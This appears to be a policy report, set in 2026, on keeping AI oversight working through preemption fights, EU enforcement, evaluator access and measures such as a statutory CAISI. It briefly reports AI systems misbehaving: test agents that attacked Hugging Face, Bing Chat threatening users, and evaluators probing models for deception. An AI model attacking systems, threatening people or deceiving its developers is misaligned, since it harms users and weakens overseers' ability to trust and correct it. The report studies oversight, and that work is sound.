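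That autumn Trump called for a single federal standard and asked Republicans to put preemption into the annual defence bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up on adding it in early December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. They had little in common except opposition to removing state rules without strong federal ones to replace them.

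On 11 December 2025 Trump used his own powers to issue Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose part of their funding from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The task force started in January 2026, but National Law Review found in May that Commerce had still not finished its list, and that two other agencies had not completed the steps the order required of them.

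The White House sent Congress a four-page legislative framework on 20 March 2026. The framework, described in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), would stop states from regulating AI development or punishing developers for other people's illegal use of their models. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and protect children and consumers. The framework had no legal force of its own.

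According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft Great American AI Act of June would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, it would have required large developers to accept outside audits and given CAISI a legal basis and $300 million over three years. The FRONTIER Act of July and Lori Trahan's proposed revision in November each narrowed the ban on state laws.

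On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that existing federal rules already override state laws that conflict with them, citing Colorado's AI Act as an example. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

Colorado is also where the lawsuits have had the clearest effect. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which covers AI used in decisions such as hiring. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had doubts about the old law from the start, so the suits may not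 have been decisive. By 29 November, neither the task force nor the trade commission's theory had produced a court ruling.

Another weakness of SB 53 is that it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and the federal government. An administration might therefore be able to shield a developer by signing a contract with it, without a vote in Congress or a win in court. California's suit against OpenAI is safer from preemption because it relies on general laws, which both the White House framework and the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave in place. OpenAI could still argue that a suit over how it tests models amounts to regulating AI development.

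### What differing state rules cost

The main argument for preemption is that companies operating nationwide cannot easily follow many different sets of rules. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* reports that 38 states passed about 100 AI measures in 2025. It argues that these rules protect the large companies they are meant to restrain, because those companies have the lawyers to deal with them and start-ups do not. At a debate described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages but limit their right to collect or keep the information they would use to do it.

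These costs are real, but they are weak evidence about frontier laws, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on large developers and have nearly the same requirements. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines. An extract from the GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that many companies will follow the strictest common standard wherever they are, so the laws of California, New York and Illinois could become a national standard in practice. This would reduce the cost of differing rules but let three states set policy for people in the other 47, who had no vote on it.

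Defenders of state laws value states' freedom to experiment. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House opposed, said in the same debate that federal law should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. He objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. He has also argued that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws.

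Federal legislation could also override AI laws in Republican states. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes a bipartisan Texas law that prohibits developing AI to encourage suicide or crime. A law professor told AP that a federal statute based on the March framework could invalidate parts of it.

Delay in Congress helps the states. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom said in May that preemption gets harder as more states pass different laws. The November elections may speed up state lawmaking. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states.

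### The European Union's powers

The EU can require more of AI developers than any American state can. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models than any state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

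The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, a year after providers' duties began. Its AI Office can demand documents and examine a model directly, including through its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

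A shortage of staff and money may limit how often the Commission uses these powers. It said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 people, but many of them work on research, innovation and other parts of AI policy. Chatham House reports that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the Act, while the largest cloud companies were forecast to invest $527 billion in 2026 alone. A regulator can spend less than the companies, but it needs to hire people who could work for them.

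Most large developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet the Act's duties. Chatham House calls the code contested, non-binding and therefore vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. That description is fair, but a company that leaves the code still has to obey the Act. Weakening the Act's duties would require new legislation, although the Commission could hold back from enforcing them without any change in the law.

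The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that companies use to choose job applicants or assess borrowers. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The amendment kept the duties on general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce them, and it banned apps that create fake nude images of real people.

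The duties on frontier models survived the negotiation that produced the delay, so the delay does not show that the EU has given up on frontier oversight. But pressure for further changes is strong. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the rules on foundation models before the Act passed, and Chatham House says that industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth have since moved the EU away from safety. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

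The EU also has an incomplete view of American companies. The Act applies mainly when a company puts a model on the European market, so it offers little control over an unreleased model that a developer uses only in the United States. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were in testing. A developer can also avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe, though it would give up a large market.

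### Britain's access to American models

UK AISI has lasted through changes of government, but it can test an American model before release only if the developer agrees, and sometimes only if the US government does too. Developers can choose not to submit a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

The export directive of June 2026 showed Washington's power over access. WAM (2026), the Emirates' news agency, reported that the institute was testing the latest models again by October, after working with both developers and the US government.

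A British law could require companies to submit any model they sell in Britain for testing, but it could not force the American government to license the export of a model that had not been released in Britain. Britain could reduce this risk by negotiating access in advance, though a later American administration could refuse to honour an informal arrangement.

### Private evaluators and company promises

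Private evaluators can sometimes do work that governments lack the staff or time for. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, and Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that models deceive their users or developers. Both have tested models before release at companies' invitation. They can publish their findings as far as their agreements allow, but they have no power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

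Companies also control how much time and information evaluators get. METR received OpenAI's o3 model about three weeks before its release in 2025 and called its evaluation preliminary. Outsiders can study a model freely once it is on sale, and they found some of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. But they could not count the failures inside the company, which California learned about through a request backed by legal powers.

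Developers' own safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because the companies that write them can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that the world would not be safer if it stopped while less careful companies carried on. That reasoning may be right for a single company, but it means that each company's promise becomes weaker as competition increases.

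SB 53 makes such changes more visible but does not prevent them. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it cannot quietly ignore the version in force. However, it can still replace a strict promise with a weaker one and comply with the weaker one. The industry body modelled on FINRA could in principle set a common minimum, but it is still a proposal.

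### When several layers fail together

States, the EU and private evaluators might still provide good protection together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each works with probability 0.6 when a dangerous model appears, and that one failing doesn't make the others more or less likely to fail. Each fails with probability 0.4, so all three fail with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and at least one works with probability 0.936.

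That figure is lower if a single event can disable more than one of the three. An administration could persuade Congress to override the state laws and use trade threats to make the Commission hold back, leaving only the private evaluators. A wider shock could disable all three, for example if companies also stopped cooperating with evaluators because no regulator expected them to. In the table, each shock has a 25 per cent chance, which is again an invented number.

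| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that at least one layer works |
|---|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 1 − 0.4³ | 0.936 |
| A shock may disable the states and the EU | 0.75 × 0.936 + 0.25 × 0.6 | 0.852 |
| A shock may disable all three | 0.75 × 0.936 | 0.702 |

Part of the fall in the last row occurs because the shock makes each layer less reliable. To isolate the effect of failing together, we can assume that each layer still works 60 per cent of the time overall. It must then work 80 per cent of the time when there is no shock, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The chance that at least one layer works becomes 0.75 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.744. The chance that all of them fail therefore rises from 6.4 to 25.6 per cent, even though each layer is as reliable as it was at the start.

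These layers already share several causes of failure. UK AISI and private evaluators both need the companies' consent. The state laws rely on frameworks that the companies write, so if companies generally weakened their frameworks, the laws would weaken too. California's general consumer law is more independent, because neither weaker company frameworks nor a narrow preemption statute would disable it.

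The calculation also assumes that one working layer is enough, which is often untrue. If a private evaluator has to discover a danger before a state can act on it, both have to work. With the same numbers, and if the two fail independently, the chance that both work is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. California's attorney general relied less on outside evaluators in 2026 because his office could both demand information from OpenAI and sue the company.

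## What preparation would keep oversight working?

One political shock can disable several kinds of oversight at once, so governments have reason to prepare while politics is calm. Most proposed preparations are meant to leave the next government with staff, information and usable legal powers, whatever it decides about AI.

### Building the ability to regulate before using it

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy rules on AI for now and spend freely on the ability to regulate later. The proposal starts from four assumptions. AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so a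 government that waits for the technology to arrive will start too late.

"Optionality" means keeping many courses of action open. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to regulate clumsily or too harshly once it becomes alarmed. Less than two months after they published their essay, the Commerce Department took sudden action against Anthropic's models, which looks much like the improvised intervention they had in mind.

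"Radical" refers to the almost unlimited money, effort and political capital that Winter and Bullock want governments to spend. They argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless is still worth paying for, because it has a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history. This test is too loose to guide a budget, because nearly any measure would pass it, and money spent on a weak measure is not available for a better one. But the sums now in dispute are tiny. CAISI gets $10 million a year, and someone could favour several times that without accepting the argument for almost unlimited spending.

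### Waiting too long, or arming the wrong government

People who want licensing or a halt to frontier development think this strategy could make governments act too late. Barnett argues that if a company releases the weights of a dangerous model while regulators are still hiring, no later law can recall every copy. Winter and Bullock also don't say how to tell when to stop preparing and start regulating, so an official who always wants more evidence could follow their advice indefinitely without regulating.

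They reply that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They add that a moratorium or a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance soon, so even people who want one should support better testing and reporting in the meantime. That is good advice unless passing a modest law on AI testing prevents a stronger one, because members of Congress may feel they have already dealt with AI.

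The opposite worry is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them, or will turn them on political enemies. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Their main safeguard is for Congress and the White House to oversee agencies. White House oversight is a weak safeguard, since the pressure on Anthropic came from the president's own appointees.

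Some kinds of government capacity are harder to abuse than others. A president could do far more against an opponent with the power to withdraw models than with skill at testing them. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act has some protection against such abuse. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, the commerce secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and Congress would receive a copy.

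### Rules whose purpose is to produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate AI. It distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because they supply the missing information.

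Governments cannot count on evidence accumulating while they wait, because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, though other researchers could have used one. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Companies that face regulation also pay for much of the research, as tobacco companies once did.

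Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence without assuming which risks are real. Developers would register frontier models, including those they never release, and report on their security, computing resources and shutdown procedures. They would assess risks themselves and have outsiders assess them too, monitor models after release, and report serious incidents. By the paper's count in February 2025, Britain and the United States each fully met one measure, by having a government institute, and the EU met nine. California and New York have since added several by state law.

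An imprecise threshold based on computing power does less harm in rules of this kind, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to fill in some unnecessary paperwork. That paperwork can be very light. Winter and Bullock estimate that Biden's unfinished reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes.

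Written records also change how companies behave. Lawyers commonly advise businesses not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff may later show the document to a jury. If the law requires the document anyway, a company has more reason to fix the danger it describes. Lawyers could respond by keeping every report vague. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, which would make an unusually uninformative one easier to spot.

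Opponents expect reporting to lead gradually to control. Casper and colleagues accept that this may happen, but say it would happen only because the information persuaded elected politicians. Their argument is mostly convincing, but the reports would mainly describe risks, and a government that reads only about risks may undervalue what a model does well.

### Records that outlast an administration

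A hostile administration can stop collecting reports, but it will find it much harder to take back those that other people already hold. The Toxics Release Inventory is a precedent. Congress created it in 1986, after a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals every year, and the Environmental Protection Agency must publish the figures. In 2006 George W. Bush's administration let many factories file shorter reports, but Congress restored the full ones in 2009. The inventory has lasted through every change of party since Ronald Reagan's presidency, and it has defenders outside Washington because local newspapers and residents use it.

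The July version of the FRONTIER Act has similar features. Large developers would publish redacted audit reports, and the Commerce Department would keep a public register of them. State attorneys general could choose to receive the audit and incident reports. A future commerce secretary who ignored an alarming report would therefore know that state officials, perhaps from the other party, could have read it too. The Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress every year on whether the outside verifiers were independent of the industry.

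An AI law could require agencies to deposit copies of the reports they receive with Congress and a national archive on the day they receive them, because an administration can take down reports published only on a government website. In early 2025, federal health agencies took down web pages and data to comply with Trump's orders, and a judge had to order them to restore some of it. Sharing reports with more offices makes leaks more likely, so if a report explains how a model broke into a network, the widely shared version would have to leave out the method.

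Whistleblowers can report what companies leave out, but California's SB 53 protects only safety staff who do so. Winter and Bullock support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill from Republican Senator Chuck Grassley. It would protect employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers, even if the company had broken no law. Whistleblowers would still need an official willing to listen, which is another reason to let them go to Congress as well as to an agency.

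### Putting CAISI into statute

For more than two years, Congress has considered giving CAISI a legal basis. MeriTalk reports that a Senate committee approved such a bill by voice vote in 2024. Two Republicans and two Democrats reintroduced it in February 2026 as the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. In the House, Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on 18 June with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

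The table compares the ways CAISI has lost influence with the text the House Science Committee took up, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

| CAISI's problem | What the bill would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A commerce secretary created it and another could close it | Establish it by law, with a list of duties that its director "shall" carry out | The law expires after five years |
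| The White House made decisions without it | Include its director in every White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and let the director write directly to the National Security Council | Officials can decide informally or ignore the advice |
| Officials told it to stop publishing | Allow the director to publish evaluations | Nothing requires publication |
| Two directors left within three months | Require the secretary to appoint a director within three months of the law's passage | No deadline for later vacancies, and no removal protection |
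| Its budget stayed at $10 million | Authorise $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | Congress still has to provide the money each year |

The list of duties may be the most valuable part because it would give CAISI's employees the kind of legal argument that slowed the dismantling of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Testing would stay voluntary, and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using information a developer gives the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. That should make companies more willing to cooperate. Read literally, though, the ban could stop officials from acting on a danger the company had revealed in testing. This is a serious flaw if the strategy is to prepare now and regulate later, but an exception for emergencies would fix most of it.

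Both parties seem to want more money for CAISI. FedScoop (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January that the centre could benefit from more resources. Obernolte called $20 million a year insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million. Roll Call reports that he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, and that the committee's chairman promised to work on it.

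An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and the annual spending bills determine what an agency gets. Congress could instead provide several years' money at once, as it did for semiconductor subsidies in 2022. This would also make it harder for a president to withhold the money until it expires. In 2025 the Trump administration held back about $4 billion in foreign aid close to the end of the budget year, and the Supreme Court let it do so while the case continued. Money that stays available for five years doesn't expire every September, though a later Congress could still cancel it.

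In late November Obernolte still hoped to get the summer's AI legislation through the House before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If he fails, the bills lapse and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Congress has yet to pass the law for a voluntary testing centre that has support in both parties, which counts against Winter and Bullock's claim that such measures are the politically realistic ones. Although these measures face less opposition than strict rules, fewer people will fight to get them floor time.

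Britain has the same gap. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the promised AI bill would make UK AISI an arm's-length body. A British government could pass a short bill that did only this, without deciding what duties to put on developers.

### Laws drafted before the crisis

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that Congress writes crisis laws mostly from proposals that already exist. After hackers got into federal agencies through SolarWinds software in 2020, Congress took up ideas from a cybersecurity commission that had published more than 80 recommendations nine months earlier. One result was a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The 2008 bank rescue also built on a plan Treasury officials had sketched months before the crash.

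The essay's third example, the PATRIOT Act, is also a warning. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked support became the core of the act, which Congress passed within seven weeks. Officials who have a draft ready can use a crisis to get powers that people would reject in calmer times. Publishing drafts and holding hearings on them before a crisis would reduce this risk, because opponents would have time to find the objectionable parts.

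Some senators began drafting AI legislation before the latest warnings about the industry. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left the industry and accused its leading companies of racing ahead irresponsibly. As lawmakers called for new rules, the Republican senator Ted Cruz said he was already writing a bill on catastrophic risks with Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had mentioned the work in July, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

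### A worked example: six months of attention, fourteen months of work

Suppose an AI accident holds politicians' attention for six months, and a law takes five months to draft, six to negotiate and three to pass. To pass the law while they have that attention, supporters would have to finish the other eight months of work before the accident, which means a complete draft and half of the negotiation.

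Suppose the prime minister resigns just after the accident and a leadership contest takes up three of the six months. Supporters then have to finish 11 of the 14 months of work before the accident, or 79 per cent of it rather than 57 per cent. That includes all the drafting and bargaining, leaving only passage for afterwards.

Prepared work is also less useful if the accident is not the expected one. If a quarter of the work has to be redone, supporters need to have prepared more of it beforehand.

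| | Full six months | Leadership contest takes three |
|---|---|---|
| Time available after the accident | 6 months | 3 months |
| Work needed beforehand | 8 months | 11 months |
| The same, if a quarter must be redone | 8 ÷ 0.75 = 10.7 months | 11 ÷ 0.75 = 14.7 months |

Supporters can do at most 11 of the 14 months' work before the accident, because nobody can pass the law in advance. With a full six months of attention afterwards, they would need to have done 10.7 months' work, which is just possible. The three-month leadership contest raises that to 14.7 months, so no amount of drafting would produce a law in time. Three months is long for a British leadership contest. The Conservatives took two months to replace Boris Johnson in 2022, and Labour took four weeks to replace Keir Starmer.

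American elections can have the same effect. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately in response to the summer's safety incidents, writing that "the Congress may not receive another warning shot." The House then left a day early for a recess that would last through the midterm elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

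### Powers that switch on at a measured threshold

If a new law might come too late, a legislature can pass one in calm times that takes effect only when a specified condition is met. Winter and Bullock recommend such if-then rules. For example, if a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, a statute might require its developer to meet a security standard before releasing it. Officials could apply the rule during a leadership contest or a scandal without further action from the legislature. People who doubt that AI will ever reach the threshold can support the rule because they expect it never to apply.

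Since 1991, American law has generally required regulators to take over a bank within 90 days of its capital falling to 2 per cent of its assets. Congress adopted the rule because regulators had let failing banks stay open in the 1980s and the losses had grown. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office found that the rule had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, since a bank's capital usually drops only after the bank is in deep trouble. An AI threshold based on deaths or damage would have the same defect. Testing what a model can do gives earlier warning but may raise false alarms.

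The measure can also go out of date. California's SB 1047 had a cost threshold of $100 million. A few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying base model. To keep such definitions current, Winter and Bullock would let an agency update them within limits set by the legislature. But a hostile administration could use that power to raise the threshold until no model met it.

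If regulatory action depends on a test result, a government could avoid acting by declining to run the test. A well-designed trigger would therefore accept results from more than one source, such as CAISI, a licensed private evaluator or a partner institute abroad. It would also give officials a deadline to act or publish their reasons for not acting. By comparison, the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act allows the commerce secretary to act but doesn't require it.

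### People on call, and practice in using them

Winter and Bullock consider recruitment the most important part of preparation and want governments to hire more experts than current rules require. They note that UK AISI has treated hiring researchers from frontier companies as a measure of its own performance under both Sunak and Starmer. H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 specialists outside normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment too.

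Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of industry experts whom the government could call in for advice in an emergency. The United States already does something similar in medicine. Members of the National Disaster Medical System keep their regular jobs and become temporary federal employees when the government needs them. Members of an AI reserve could get security clearances and declare their financial interests in advance, because both steps take too long in a crisis.

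A reserve helps most when an agency has lost staff after an election. It helps much less under a hostile administration, which can decline to call up the experts or exclude them for having worked at a company it dislikes, as apparently happened to Collin Burns. Such an administration can also repurpose the unit, as Trump did in January 2025 with the U.S. Digital Service, a White House team of technologists that he turned into the base for Elon Musk's campaign to cut the federal workforce. In an accident involving several companies, the experts' employers would need them at the same time. Letting Congress call up the reserve too would solve the problem of an administration that refuses to use it, but not the problem of employers needing the same experts.

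Emergency exercises cost even less. Officials, developers and foreign partners would spend a day or two responding to an invented accident. They might find out who can lawfully tell a company to shut down a model on a Sunday night, or whether UK AISI may examine it while American export controls apply. Officials had to improvise answers to these questions in the summer of 2026.

Pandemic exercises have a discouraging record. In October 2016 British officials spent three days rehearsing for a severe flu outbreak and found that the country was not ready. Britain's Covid inquiry reported in 2024 that the government had not acted on many of the lessons, partly because it had moved staff to preparations for leaving the EU without a deal. In Washington, Obama's officials took Trump's incoming team through a pandemic scenario a week before the 2017 inauguration. By the time Covid arrived, most of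 the Trump officials who attended had left. An exercise stays useful through a change of government only if officials repeat it for each new team, and it achieves little unless somebody has to report publicly which faults have been fixed.

### Coalitions across parties

None of these preparations will last long if one party comes to see them as the other's project. The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on 19 November 2026, is a small attempt to prevent that. It has three co-chairs and 26 other founding members. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the 26, a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulation. Co-chair Nathaniel Moran of Texas is also a Republican, bringing the total to eight of 29.

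Besides its rapid-response briefings, the caucus will endorse bills and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). The briefings could save weeks at the start of a crisis, when most members would otherwise rely on news reports and lobbyists. But a caucus is a voluntary group that can't subpoena companies or send bills to the floor, and developers can decline to attend its briefings.

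Its members want very different things. Greg Casar sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, while Obernolte wants one federal rule in place of state laws. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) explains how such people can still work together through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. People in such an agreement support the same measure for different reasons, without settling their deeper dispute. One member might vote for incident reporting to prevent a catastrophe and another to keep Chinese spies out of American laboratories.

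Their main historical example is missile defence. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of natural and social scientists agreed on one concrete aim, limiting defences against nuclear missiles, and kept in touch with both American officials and Soviet scientists. Their work helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty lasted 30 years, through several changes of the party in the White House, until George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it.

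Stix and Maas also describe how these agreements fail. Partners who never settled why they agreed cannot tell when a new question might split them. They may also agree only on a phrase. The caucus's shared aim of "targeted guardrails" is vague enough for almost anyone to accept, and it will mean more if the members endorse a particular text. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, Crowell & Moring reports, but its two authors were already divided over state laws.

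### Should one government bind the next?

Sometimes voters elect a party because it promises to undo existing oversight. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump's supporters would have seen a law designed to survive his victory as an attempt to cancel their votes. This objection is strongest where the science is uncertain, because the outgoing government has no better claim to be right than its successor. A party that entrenches strict rules should also expect its opponents to entrench lax ones when they take power.

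In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws that would have bound every state government elected in that time. A later Congress could have repealed the ban, but Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a broad ban would probably have stayed in place.

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not control it afterwards. He concluded that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that some acts of one generation benefit the next, so the next may fairly be obliged to honour them, and that people couldn't rely on laws that constantly expired.

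How far a government can bind its successors depends on the country's constitution. A British government can hardly do so. A 2011 law required two-thirds of the House of Commons to agree to most early elections, but in 2019 Boris Johnson got around it with a short act that needed only a simple majority. In the United States, the filibuster and the veto make any statute, wise or not, harder to repeal.

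Doing nothing also constrains later governments. If a government keeps no record of what companies have built, the next one cannot recover that information just by taking office. So preserving a later government's ability to see and act is different from deciding for it what to do.

| Preserves the ability to see and act | Locks in a particular policy |
|---|---|
| Several years' money for a testing institute | A fixed list of tests that only a new statute can change |
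| Incident reports that several offices hold | A permanent ban on a class of models |
| An emergency power whose orders expire | A ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| A threshold that an agency can revise if it gives reasons | A cost or computing threshold written into the statute |

The measures listed on the left are much easier to defend to someone who voted for the other side, but they are not neutral. A testing institute will publish findings that add to the pressure on governments to intervene, and a party elected to leave AI alone may resent paying for them. That party should be able to close the institute by winning an ordinary vote in public. But the preparations can fairly prevent a government from quietly getting the same result by leaving posts empty or suppressing reports.

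As a compromise, Congress could give the centre's legal basis an expiry date, such as the five-year limit in H.R. 9363, so that a later Congress has to decide again. But 41 senators could then block a renewal that most of their colleagues wanted, and the legal basis would lapse. Congress has sometimes avoided this problem by guaranteeing in statute a vote with limited debate, as it has for trade agreements. A similar clause would let a simple majority in each chamber decide whether to keep the centre, though the president could still veto the renewal.
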